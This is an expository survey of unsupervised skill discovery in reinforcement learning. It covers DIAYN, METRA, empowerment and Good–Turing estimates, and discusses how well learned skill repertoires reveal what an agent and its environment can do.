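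An agent's starting weights can greatly help or hinder its learning of a new task. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods by giving each agent two million steps without a task reward and then 100,000 steps of training on a task. A two-legged walker that had first learned DIAYN skills scored 184 at running, against 325 for one that trained on the task alone. A four-legged agent did better with DIAYN, scoring 347 against 157 without it. If an agent fails to learn something in a short period of retraining, its starting weights may be the reason.

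### Predictable skills and distant states

The DIAYN reward stops growing once the discriminator is certain which skill the agent is using, so the agent has no further reason to make its skills more different, even if they differ only slightly. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, saw this when training 100 skills for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. When they gave one discriminator everything the robot sensed about its speed, tilt and joints, the reward rose faster than in any of their other versions, but most of the skills were motionless poses.

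To measure coverage, Cui and colleagues divided the range of each measurement of speed and tilt into 50 intervals and calculated the share of intervals that the skills reached. Coverage was 22.2 per cent with the single discriminator and 49.6 per cent with the best version that used only one discriminator. It rose to 58.7 per cent with three separate discriminators for speed, tilt and joints. The measure ignores joint angles, so it gives little credit for different ways of standing still, but this probably matters little if the goal is a walking robot.

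DADS, short for Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills (Sharma, 2020), gives the agent a high reward when different skills change the environment in different ways and the change each skill causes is easy to predict. A network called the skill-dynamics model predicts this change from the current state and the active skill.

Xiao and colleagues point out that DIAYN and DADS approach the same quantity from opposite ends, since

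$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z).$$

DIAYN uses the first form, in which it should be possible to identify the skill from the states the agent visits. DADS uses the second, in which the skills together should produce varied results, but each skill's own results should be predictable.

With DADS, a simulated ant learned to gallop and skip, a humanoid learned several gaits, and a robotic hand found different ways to turn an object. A later version trained a real four-legged robot, D'Kitty, from random weights. After training, a planner can chain the skill-dynamics model's predictions to estimate where each skill would lead, then choose the one with the highest expected reward. This let the simulated ant and humanoid pass through a series of checkpoints without further training. The model is close to a set of capability descriptions, because it predicts the change each skill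 would produce in a given state, though its predictions are less reliable in states unlike those it was trained on.

METRA, a method from 2024 whose name comes from "metric-aware abstraction", rewards skills for reaching states that are many steps apart. It learns a function $\varphi$ that turns each state into a point in a smaller space, and it treats the skill code $z$ as a direction in that space. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, give the objective as

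$$\sup_{\pi,\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\big)^\top z\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \varphi(s) - \varphi(s') \rVert_2 \leq 1$$

for every pair of states $s, s'$ that are one step apart. At each step, the agent earns a reward for how far it has moved in the direction $z$. The intermediate terms of the sum cancel, leaving $(\varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0))^\top z$, so what counts is the total displacement over the run.

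The constraint stops any single step from moving the agent more than one unit, so two states 40 steps apart can be at most 40 units apart. If the robot takes 40 steps to reach the far wall and one step to tilt its gripper, reaching the wall can earn up to 40 times as much reward as tilting. Unlike a DIAYN skill, a METRA skill therefore earns little reward for a slight but recognisable change of pose.

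The objective comes from a different measure of dependence. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, start from the Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution $p(s,z)$ and the product $p(s)p(z)$, which would be equal if the skills had no influence on the states. This distance is the largest possible gap between two averages of a function $f$:

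$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \sup_{f}\,\big(M_{\text{matched}}(f) - M_{\text{shuffled}}(f)\big).$$

$M_{\text{matched}}$ is the average of $f(s,z)$ when each state is paired with the code that led to it, and $M_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the average when states and codes are paired at random. The value of $f$ may change by no more than the distance between its inputs. METRA applies this to the final state and sets $f(s,z) = \varphi(s)^\top z$. If the codes average to zero, the shuffled average is zero, and so is the expected value of $\varphi(s_0)^\top z$, because the code does not affect where a run starts. Subtracting this expected value from the matched average gives the sum that METRA maximises.

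The contrast between METRA and mutual-information methods is less sharp than it first appears. Lintunen and Machado recount that researchers who re-examined METRA in 2025 found a connection between how it learns $\varphi$ and contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. This led them to a related method, contrastive successor features (CSF). Successor features are predictions of the features an agent will encounter if it keeps following a given policy.

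### Results from 2025 and 2026

SD3, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, compares the regions that different skills visit. Let $d_z(s)$ be the state occupancy of skill $z$, meaning the share of time it spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The agent's reward for visiting $s$ is

$$r_z(s) = \log \frac{\lambda\, d_z(s)}{\lambda\, d_z(s)\,p(z) + \sum_{z' \neq z} d_{z'}(s)\,p(z')}.$$

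The reward is high in states that skill $z$ visits often and the other skills seldom visit. With $\lambda = 1$, the denominator is the average occupancy over all skills, and the expected reward is exactly the mutual information $I(S;Z)$. Xiao and colleagues prove that for larger $\lambda$ the expected reward exceeds $I(S;Z)$ by at most $\log \lambda$. SD3 therefore has much the same objective as DIAYN, but it adds a bonus for states that the active skill has rarely visited.

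In a two-dimensional maze, the ten skills learned with either DIAYN or DADS were easy to tell apart but never reached the far right side. CIC, an exploration-based method, covered the whole maze, but its skills followed tangled, overlapping paths. SD3's skills reached the farthest point and stayed distinct. On 12 tasks for a walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm, SD3 scored 77.37 per cent of expert performance, averaged over the middle half of the results, while METRA scored 61.01 per cent. SD3 led CIC and another method, BeCL, by only about two percentage points. The agents trained for 100,000 steps on each task before they were scored, so these scores measure how well the skills prepare an agent to learn.

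Many environments are symmetric. On open ground, for example, an ant that can walk north could walk east by making the same movements after a quarter turn. Chang and colleagues build this symmetry into the network in their method, GISD, so that rotating both the state and the skill code rotates the policy's actions and leaves the reward unchanged. They prove that if the environment is symmetric, this restriction still allows the best achievable value of the objective.

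Chang and colleagues drew 48 skills at random and recorded where each one took the agent. GISD's skills covered more ground than METRA's, both for the ant, where the symmetry was quarter turns, and for a four-legged robot that learned from camera images, where it was mirror reflection. METRA often produced clusters of skills that differed only slightly in direction, so a long list of codes may contain many near-copies. Symmetry also makes skills harder to count, since one gait in four directions could reasonably count as one skill or as four. A wall near the starting point would break the symmetry, and being able to walk north would then no longer guarantee being able to walk east.

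Park and colleagues' work bears most directly on capabilities. They trained METRA skills from a single starting position, then moved the agent and ran the same skill codes again with the same weights. The paths changed markedly, so a code that had seemed to send the agent in a fixed direction had effects that depended on where the agent was.

The paper's method, GenDa, changes METRA in two ways. METRA's $\varphi$ keeps changing during training, so the codes stored with old recordings gradually stop describing what those runs did. GenDa replaces each stored code with the run's direction according to the current $\varphi$. It also changes the policy's input. Since $\varphi$ mostly captures things like location, GenDa gives the policy a summary of what $\varphi$ leaves out, such as the body's posture.

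To compare the methods, Park and colleagues froze the skills and trained a second policy to choose among them to reach goals. The table shows how often the agents succeeded when they received measurements of their state instead of images.

| Body and starting position | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 52% | 35% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 4% | 8% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot, fixed start | 81% | 50% | 78% |
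| Four-legged robot, random start | 4% | 1% | 35% |

From a fixed start, METRA's four-legged robot did slightly better than GenDa's, so an investigator who tested only that condition would have seen no weakness. The second policy trained for only 20,000 steps, and more training might have helped it use codes whose effects vary from place to place. Still, the description "this code makes the robot walk north" was reliable only near the original starting point.

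GenDa also needs less data for some tasks. After two million steps of skill discovery instead of ten million, its humanoid still reached 73 per cent of goals from a fixed start and 77 per cent from random starts. But in the hardest maze, success fell from 41 to 14 per cent.

### Wayfarer's options

The methods described so far finish discovering skills before they start on a task. Wayfarer learns its options while it is learning to play an Atari game, so the same agent has the skills and earns the score. Lintunen and Machado base the options on the graph Laplacian, a mathematical description of which states lead to which. A network learns functions $u_i$ from the agent's experience. Each function assigns a number to every observation, and that number changes as little as possible from one moment to the next.

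In the two-room flat, the smoothest useful function of this kind would have low values in one room and high values in the other, with a steep change at the doorway. Wayfarer trains one option to increase the function and another to decrease it, with the reward

$$r = \pm\big(u_i(x_{t+n}) - u_i(x_t)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $n = 3$. One option would learn to enter the second room and the other to come back. Wayfarer uses five such functions and so has ten options.

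Slow changes may not be caused by the agent. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, an early version of the smoothest function tracked the two slowest cars, so an option trained on it would have been rewarded for the movement of traffic it could not affect. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the network to infer the agent's actions from pairs of observations. With this addition, the function tracked the player's position on the road.

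In normal play, an option has a one-in-five chance of stopping at each step, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second. To see what the options had learned, Lintunen and Machado switched the stopping rule off. In Private Eye, a detective game, a single option guided the detective through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes, avoiding dead ends. After 6 per cent of training, it already led the detective to a gun needed for the case. An agent choosing one action at a time would have to make about 600 correct decisions to get there.

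Changing the conditions the agent ran under, without changing its weights, produced a long, coherent behaviour. Someone who watched only recordings of normal play would have seen fragments of this behaviour, mixed with other options and single actions, and might not have recognised it as one skill.

The options also helped Wayfarer score higher. It reached a median of about 5,100 points in Montezuma's Revenge, slightly above the human reference of 4,753, while Rainbow and IQN, two established agents without options, scored zero. Across ten difficult games, Wayfarer's median score was 2.5 times that of a version that learned without options, but its mean score was only about a fifth higher.

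To test whether the options also worked in unfamiliar places, Lintunen and Machado took a copy of Wayfarer from very early in its training on Montezuma's Revenge, when it had seen only the first room, and ran two of its options in other rooms without further learning. One moved right and climbed down ladders from several starting points. The other moved left, using ropes and even a pole that looked like a rope. Both avoided the deadly skulls. These options worked better in new surroundings than the METRA skills did after a change of starting position, but the two were selected from ten, and a handful of successful runs doesn't establish a success rate.

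## How much of what is possible a discovered repertoire covers

How much of an agent's possible behaviour a repertoire of 50 skills covers depends on how many behaviours its body and surroundings allow. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, partly answered the question of coverage for methods that, like DIAYN, maximise the mutual information between skills and states. They treat every policy as a point in space, then ask which points the discovered skills occupy.

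### Policies as points in a triangle

A policy's coordinates are its state occupancy,

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P_t^\pi(s),$$

where $P_t^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. In an environment with three states, the occupancy is three numbers that add up to 1, so every policy lies somewhere in the triangle with corners (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Usually only part of the triangle is achievable. An agent that starts in the first state, for example, has to spend at least some of its time there.

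Eysenbach and colleagues plot six policies in such a triangle and note that every mixture of them is also achievable. An agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose which one to follow. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents or holes. Each corner can be achieved by a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state.

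Suppose a robot starts in a hallway between a kitchen and a bedroom. It can drive into either room, where it then stays, or it can brake. The floor is slippery, so braking holds the robot in the hallway only half the time. Otherwise it slides into one of the two rooms, with equal chances. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the three deterministic policies have these occupancies:

| Policy | Hallway | Kitchen | Bedroom |
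|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the kitchen | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Drive to the bedroom | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Keep braking | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

These points are the corners of a smaller triangle, which contains the occupancy of every other policy the robot could follow. Tossing a coin to choose between the policy that drives to the kitchen and the one that brakes gives a hallway share of 7/12. A single policy can produce the same occupancy by braking with probability 4/7 whenever the robot is in the hallway. This probability is more than a half because the braking policy keeps the robot in the hallway longer and so accounts for more of the decisions made there.

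If a task's reward depends only on the state, the expected return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r(s).$$

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a weighted sum always reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, though other points may tie with it. So for every state-based reward, some best policy lies at a corner. Every corner is also best for some reward. For example, a reward of 1 for being in the hallway gives the braking policy 2/3 and the other two policies 1/2 each.

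A repertoire with one policy at every corner would therefore contain a best policy for every state-based task. The same holds for tasks that reward actions if the state includes the previous action. If a task depends on the order of events, such as fetching the key before touching the crate, the state has to record that order.

The polytope depends on the robot's body and surroundings, not on any particular network. It shows what some policy could do there, which is a broader standard than what an agent with fixed weights can do.

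### Corners that no skill reaches

The mutual information between states and skills is the average divergence of each skill's occupancy from the average occupancy of all the skills:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d_z \,\|\, \bar d\,\big)\right], \qquad \bar d = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[d_z].$$

A method that maximises this quantity favours policies far from the average, which pushes the skills to the corners. So if training works perfectly, every discovered skill is the best possible policy for some reward. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that all the skills in use are equally far from the average, and that any policy closer to it gets no skill code.

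Braking is one of the policies that maximising mutual information excludes. If half the codes drive to the kitchen and half to the bedroom, the average occupancy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each driving skill has a divergence of 0.35 from this average, while braking has only 0.06. Giving a third of the codes to braking would lower the mutual information from 0.35 to 0.24. A robot with 50 codes would do best to learn 25 copies of the kitchen skill and 25 of the bedroom skill, and it would never learn to stay in the hallway. Eysenbach and colleagues show a similar three-state environment in which the objective produces only two distinct skills.

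With $|S|$ states, the method also normally finds at most $|S|$ distinct skills. The average occupancy has $|S|-1$ free coordinates, and the skills' common distance from it is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, because it must lie at exactly that distance. After $|S|$ skills, there are normally no unknowns left, and another corner could join only if it happened to lie at the same distance.

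The polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, the agent can learn up to 10 skills, while the polytope can have up to 1,048,576 corners. Allowing more codes doesn't add skills, since the extra codes duplicate ones the agent already has.

This limit on the number of distinct skills hardly matters for a robot with a camera, because there are far more possible images than codes anyone would use. More importantly, some corners can stay uncovered even with unlimited codes and perfect training. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that each skill can be any policy. In practice, skills share one network, which may be unable to represent some policies. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether real networks learn even fewer distinct skills than the theory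 allows.

Two obvious changes to the method also fail to give full coverage. Measuring the mutual information between skills and state–action pairs raises the limit to $|S| \cdot |A|$ skills, but in an example with three states and four actions it still covered only three of the six corners. Training one policy for each state–action pair, with a reward for that pair alone, can also miss optimal policies. In a three-state counterexample, none of the resulting policies was best for a reward given in either of two states. Similarly, a tester who sends a robot to every location in turn could miss some of the behaviours it is capable of.

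Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, add that high mutual information does not even guarantee varied skills. In their three-state example, five corners are equally far from the average, so a set of three well-separated corners scores the same on the objective as a set of three in which two nearly coincide.

To address this, Yang and colleagues measure differences with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the states are. One of their objectives finds more corners than mutual information does, and another algorithm, PWSEP, can in theory find all of them. They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Even if PWSEP worked on a large problem, an auditor could not read through a list of a million corners and would still have to choose which ones to inspect.

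A repertoire can also miss opportunities to learn about the environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a five-state environment in which only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. They prove that every best-scoring set of DIAYN skills takes this action at most half the time. Rewarding an agent for spreading its time widely over states can do worse. In a separate three-state example, every policy that maximises this spread moves to a random, uninformative state and stays there.

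### A good starting point for learning

The same geometry gives mutual-information methods a guarantee. An agent that will later face an unknown reward should start close to whichever policy turns out to be best. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting from a starting occupancy $d$ to a reward $r$ as

$$C(d,r) = \min_{d'} \left[\max_{d^+} \mathbb{E}_{d^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{d'}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d' \,\|\, d)\right],$$

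where $d$, $d'$ and $d^+$ are all achievable occupancies. The difference between the two expectations is the regret, meaning the reward the agent gives up by settling for $d'$ instead of the best occupancy. The divergence is a charge for moving away from the starting point. Their theorem is that

$$\min_d \max_r C(d,r) = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z),$$

and that the best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

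For the robot in the hallway, this average is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The kitchen and bedroom policies are each 0.35 away from it, and no achievable policy is farther. A robot that started from the kitchen policy would be infinitely far from the bedroom policy by this measure, because the kitchen policy never enters the bedroom. The braking policy is only 0.06 from the average, which is why it got no code. A repertoire can therefore leave out a behaviour and still be good preparation for learning it.

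The guarantee is about the worst possible reward, so another starting point might be better for the tasks people actually set. It also assumes that the agent learns by making one exact step directly in the space of occupancies. A real agent has to change its network's weights and then collect data to find out which states it now visits. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this model of learning as somewhat unrealistic.

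Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one of the skills, usually a promising one, and not from their average. They propose measuring the largest distance, across all tasks, between the best occupancy for a task and the nearest learned skill. This is closer to how people use repertoires, and it again penalizes a repertoire for missing corners. Both measures concern what an agent could be trained to do, so neither could show that a robot with its present weights would stay in the hallway if someone wanted it to.

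### A centimetre or ten metres

DIAYN often stops well short of the ideal repertoire, because its reward reaches a ceiling while the skills are still very similar. Suppose 50 equally likely skills each drive the robot to a different mark on a straight line, and the robot stops with a random error of about a millimetre (one standard deviation). An ideal discriminator, which has to guess the code from the stopping point, would give these average rewards:

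| Distance between neighbouring marks | Average DIAYN reward |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.5 |
| 1 centimetre | 3.91 |
| 10 metres | 3.91 |

The highest possible average is $\log 50$, or about 3.912. The robot raises the average a lot by moving the marks from a millimetre to a centimetre apart. This brings it within a hundred-thousandth of the maximum, so spreading the marks across a building would add almost nothing.

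Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the problem to mutual information not depending on distance, so multiplying every distance by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, scored simulated ants by the number of unit squares their skills visited, minus any squares in forbidden areas. In a task where the ant had to avoid a hole, DIAYN scored 4.2 and METRA 1,179. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, where DIAYN favoured states that were easy to tell apart and did not help exploration.

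METRA avoids this ceiling because its reward can keep growing with the number of steps between states. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) explains that several distance measures fit into the same objective, each producing a different method. Each measure rewards different kinds of differences between states, so the choice of measure determines which behaviours the repertoire will favour.

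Measuring distance in steps handles irreversible actions poorly. An agent might drop a key down a drain in one step, but no number of steps would get it back. METRA represents states as points in an ordinary space, where distance is the same in both directions, so the distance between two states can't exceed the number of steps in the shorter journey. Dropping the key can then count for at most one unit, the same as tilting the gripper. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge that their measure may be too restrictive where journeys are much easier in one direction, and they suggest replacing it with an asymmetric distance. This is a serious gap for an owner worried about damage, because quick, irreversible acts are often the ones that matter most.

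### Motions that end where they began

METRA has a different problem with repetitive behaviour. Because it rewards only the total displacement over a run, $(\varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0))^\top z$, the total reward is zero for every code $z$ if the run ends in the state where it began. Suppose the robot carries the key into the second room, then brings it back and returns to its starting position. The return trip cancels the reward from the way out. An auditor might well want to know that the robot can make this round trip, but METRA gives the trip no more total reward than standing still.

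*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid. The humanoid's observations described its body from its own point of view, without its position in the world. After a full walking cycle, its legs were back in nearly the same pose, so its observations were nearly the same too, and the METRA reward for walking fell to about zero. METRA can teach an ant to walk when the state includes the ant's position, but it then rewards the ant for getting somewhere, whatever its gait.

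Adding the position or a clock to the humanoid's observations would make the first and last states differ, but Rho and colleagues found that the added quantity came to dominate the learned space. The policy learned mostly to change that quantity instead of making meaningful movements.

Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, argue that METRA also favours fast movement and gives an agent no reason to vary its rhythm. Their method, PSD, replaces straight-line movement with movement around a circle. The policy receives a number $L$ and learns to repeat its behaviour every $2L$ steps. A second network, the encoder, places states that are $L$ steps apart at opposite ends of a circle with diameter $L$. Consecutive states should be

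$$L \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2L}\right)$$

apart, which is the side of a regular polygon with $2L$ sides drawn inside the circle. For $L = 10$, each step should cover about 1.56 units, and 20 such steps bring the agent back to where it began. The agent's reward is highest when its steps have exactly this length, so completing the loop costs it nothing.

PSD also searches for the slowest and fastest rhythms the body can manage. It widens the current range of $L$ if the policy scores well at the edge, and narrows it if the policy scores badly. This gives some evidence about the body's limits, although a failure at the edge could also mean that the policy needed more training. Park, Cho and colleagues combined PSD with METRA and got a more varied repertoire than either method produced alone. An auditor could likewise run several methods with different objectives, since a behaviour that earns nothing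 under one may earn a high reward under another.

### Steering the search

For complicated bodies, a wide search may find mostly useless behaviour. Controlling the humanoid used by Rho and colleagues means setting 69 numbers at every step, and when trained with METRA it learned to move its arms, legs, torso and head in arbitrary ways. Guided skill discovery adds some human judgement about which behaviours are worth finding.

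Rho and colleagues supplied 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before the agent began training, an encoder learned to give each motion its own direction in the space of skill codes. The agent then trained with a DIAYN reward, sometimes using the code for a recorded motion and sometimes a random code. The reward taught it to imitate a recorded motion when given that motion's code, and it learned variations when given other codes. The recordings contained only one sidestep, to the right, but the agent learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. It also learned to punch at targets that did not appear in the recordings.

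When recordings guide a search for skills, most of the skills it finds resemble the recorded movements. If a humanoid trained on recordings of walking and punching never picks up a chair, that is only weak evidence that it couldn't. An unguided search that produces only twitching is no better evidence about chairs, and the guided search at least shows how much the agent can vary a punch.

Written knowledge about a task can also steer which skills an agent learns. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the manual of Craftax, a survival and crafting game, and proposes skills, listing the conditions each requires and the effects it should have. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each skill. After the first successful runs, the language model compares its description of the skill with what happened and corrects it. In the simpler version of the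 game, the agent collected a diamond in 88.2 per cent of runs, 1.9 times the rate of the best alternative method.

SCALAR's list comes close to a set of capability descriptions, and comparing it with successful runs makes it more trustworthy than the language model's first guess. It has gaps mainly because the agent can learn only skills the language model proposes, and because a filter removes any proposal whose effects the existing skills can already achieve. The filter would therefore exclude a second, more destructive way to get iron. The descriptions also omit details, so an entry for collecting iron may record that the agent now has iron, but not that it is badly hurt and standing next to a monster.

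Human preferences are a third source of guidance. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) uses videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour. COLLIE, the method of Luan and colleagues, has a labeller mark short pieces of the agent's own behaviour as good, neutral or bad. It multiplies the METRA reward by a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 2, which is higher for states that resemble the good examples and lower for states that resemble the bad ones. Most tasks used only 40 labelled pieces of 20 steps each. The labels came from a program that applied fixed rules, so people with less consistent opinions might give worse guidance.

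In one task, the ant was supposed to stay in the northern part of the floor. METRA spread its skills in every direction and scored −1,426, because most of the squares it visited were forbidden. COLLIE scored 1,333, close to the 1,381 scored by a version with hand-written guidance. In another task, the labels marked flips as bad, and the half-cheetah learned to run without flipping.

Guiding skill discovery with labels is a sensible way to prepare a robot for work, but it makes the repertoire misleading as an audit. A reader who found no flips in the half-cheetah's repertoire might conclude that it cannot flip, although DIAYN taught the same kind of body to do so. The labels suppressed behaviour that a safety inspector would want to see. Anyone who publishes a guided repertoire should therefore also publish the guidance used to produce it.

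An inspector could also search for ways to produce flips or blocked doorways by reversing the labels, so that these count as good. COLLIE's formula allows this, though Luan and colleagues did not try it. Such a search would cover the hazards on the inspector's list more thoroughly, but would be less likely to find a hazard that nobody had thought of. COLLIE might help with unexpected hazards because it shows the labeller the pieces of behaviour least like those already labelled.

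### The chance of something new

Corners and distances describe what an environment allows. An observer who has only recordings can ask a narrower question: how likely is the next run to show a kind of behaviour that has not appeared before? The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a surprisingly simple answer. If $n$ is the number of runs and $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, then

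$$\text{chance of a new kind} \approx \frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

In the 200 recorded runs in the two-room flat, the robot threw the key out of reach once and wedged the crate in the doorway once. Every other kind of behaviour it showed appeared more than once, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind of behaviour is 2/200, or 1 per cent. At 20 runs a day, the owner should expect to wait about five days for something new.

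This works because any of the 200 runs can stand in for the next, unseen one. If we remove one at random, its kind is missing from the other 199 only if it was the sole example of that kind. Two of the runs are sole examples, so the chance of removing one of them is 2 in 200.

The estimate is rough because it rests on so few rare events. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) give a limit of $2/(n+1)$ on its average error. For 200 runs, that is about one percentage point, as large as the estimate itself. Chance variation adds more uncertainty. If the number of one-off behaviours follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a count of two is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. Lee and Böhme also used a search algorithm to construct estimators whose mean squared error was about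 80 per cent of Good–Turing's.

The estimate assumes that the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption would fail if the robot were still learning, or if each run began with the crate where the last one had left it. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of behaviour. The observer put all 44 runs of aimless wandering in one row, but someone who treated each route as a separate kind would have 46 one-off behaviours and an estimate of 23 per cent. The observer should settle the categories before counting.

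The estimate applies only to the conditions under which the runs were collected, because changing the conditions changes the distribution. If all 200 runs used the skill code $z = 3$, the 1 per cent applies to further runs with $z = 3$. With $z = 7$, or with a second crate in the room, every run might show something new.

An investigator could apply the same formula to a discovered repertoire by drawing skill codes at random and running each one. For the robot in the slippery hallway, 200 runs would produce about 100 trips to the kitchen and 100 to the bedroom. No behaviour would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. But the estimate covers only behaviours the codes can produce, so it leaves out braking, which the robot's body and surroundings allow but no code produces.

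The estimate also doesn't account for harm. The robot's next new behaviour in the flat might be a harmless spin or pushing the crate against a heater, and both count equally towards the 1 per cent. An owner who would accept a spin every five days would need far more than 200 runs to be comfortable about the heater. They would probably learn more by putting the crate near the heater and watching what the robot does.

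## What an agent's skills reveal about its environment

Every recording of an agent also records its surroundings, and accidents reveal as much about those surroundings as controlled actions do. If a robot pushes a crate across the floor even once, the crate is not bolted down. A run in which the robot accidentally wedges the crate in a doorway still shows that the crate fits there.

An observer can work out from an agent's repertoire of skills which states the agent can reach, which passages connect regions, and which objects move independently. In a simulator, the observer may also find rules that the designers never intended. These conclusions are strong when the repertoire contains the relevant behaviour, but much weaker otherwise.

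### How many outcomes an agent can choose between

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its future sensor readings. For a starting state $r$, a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n$ and the sensor reading $S$ that follows,

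$$\mathcal{E}(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S \mid r).$$

Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing the actions, so it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. A robot trained never to touch the crate has the same empowerment as an untrained robot in the same spot with the same body and sensors.

If every action sequence has one certain outcome, the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcomes. This entropy is highest when the agent makes all reachable outcomes equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. A robot that can reach 2 end states from its cell has an empowerment of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and one that can reach 16 has $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Empowerment is lower when outcomes are uncertain. If each of two commands leads to its intended end state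 only 90 per cent of the time, and to the other one otherwise, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless grid. At each step, the agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. With no obstacles, it could reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits. They then added a box, and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent's sensor reported the box's position.

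| Box | Agent senses the box | Agent doesn't sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some paths, leaving as few as 58 cells within reach. A pushable box adds options, because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. From the best starting cell, the agent and box can end up in about 221 combinations of positions. If the agent can't sense the pushable box, the box has no effect on empowerment, even though the agent still pushes it.

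Later definitions make empowerment's dependence on the agent explicit. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the choice of sensor determines which parts of the future state count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an embodied agent and its environment. An empowerment map of the flat therefore shows what one particular robot can affect and sense there.

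The original definition also assumes that the agent fixes its action sequence in advance. Suppose a slippery patch sends a robot at random to one of two spots. From the first spot, a left turn leads to the kitchen and a right turn to the bedroom, while from the second the directions are reversed. If the robot commits to a turn beforehand, it has no influence over which room it enters, so its empowerment over the final room is 0 bits. If it can see where it landed before turning, it can choose the room, and its empowerment is 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this closed-loop form, in which the agent can react to what it observes. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than the original form because the agent can always ignore its observations.

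The closed-loop form also connects empowerment with skills. If 16 skill codes reliably take the robot from one starting state to 16 distinguishable end states in the time allowed, its empowerment in that starting state is at least 4 bits. It could be much higher, since the repertoire may be incomplete. The kind of end state also matters, because 16 tilts of the gripper and 16 different rooms both count as 4 bits.

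### Rooms, corridors and one-way passages

To see how regions connect, an investigator can draw the environment as a graph, with a node for every state and an arrow for every possible transition. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, derive skills from such a graph. They first divide the states into clusters that have many connections inside them and few between them, by looking for the division with the highest modularity,

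$$\sum_i \left(e_{ii} - \rho\, a_i^2\right),$$

where $e_{ii}$ is the share of connections with both ends in cluster $i$, $a_i$ is the share with at least one end there, and $\rho$ controls how finely the graph divides.

Suppose a tiny flat has two rooms joined by one doorway, and each room has four positions arranged in a square. Each room has four connections, and the doorway adds a ninth. With $\rho = 1$, dividing the flat by room scores highest, at 0.27, compared with 0 for treating it as one cluster and −0.49 for cutting across both rooms. With $\rho = 0.05$, the value that Evans and Şimşek used for most of their much larger graphs, this flat would become a single cluster and the doorway would no longer stand out. The analyst's settings therefore partly determine what counts as a region.

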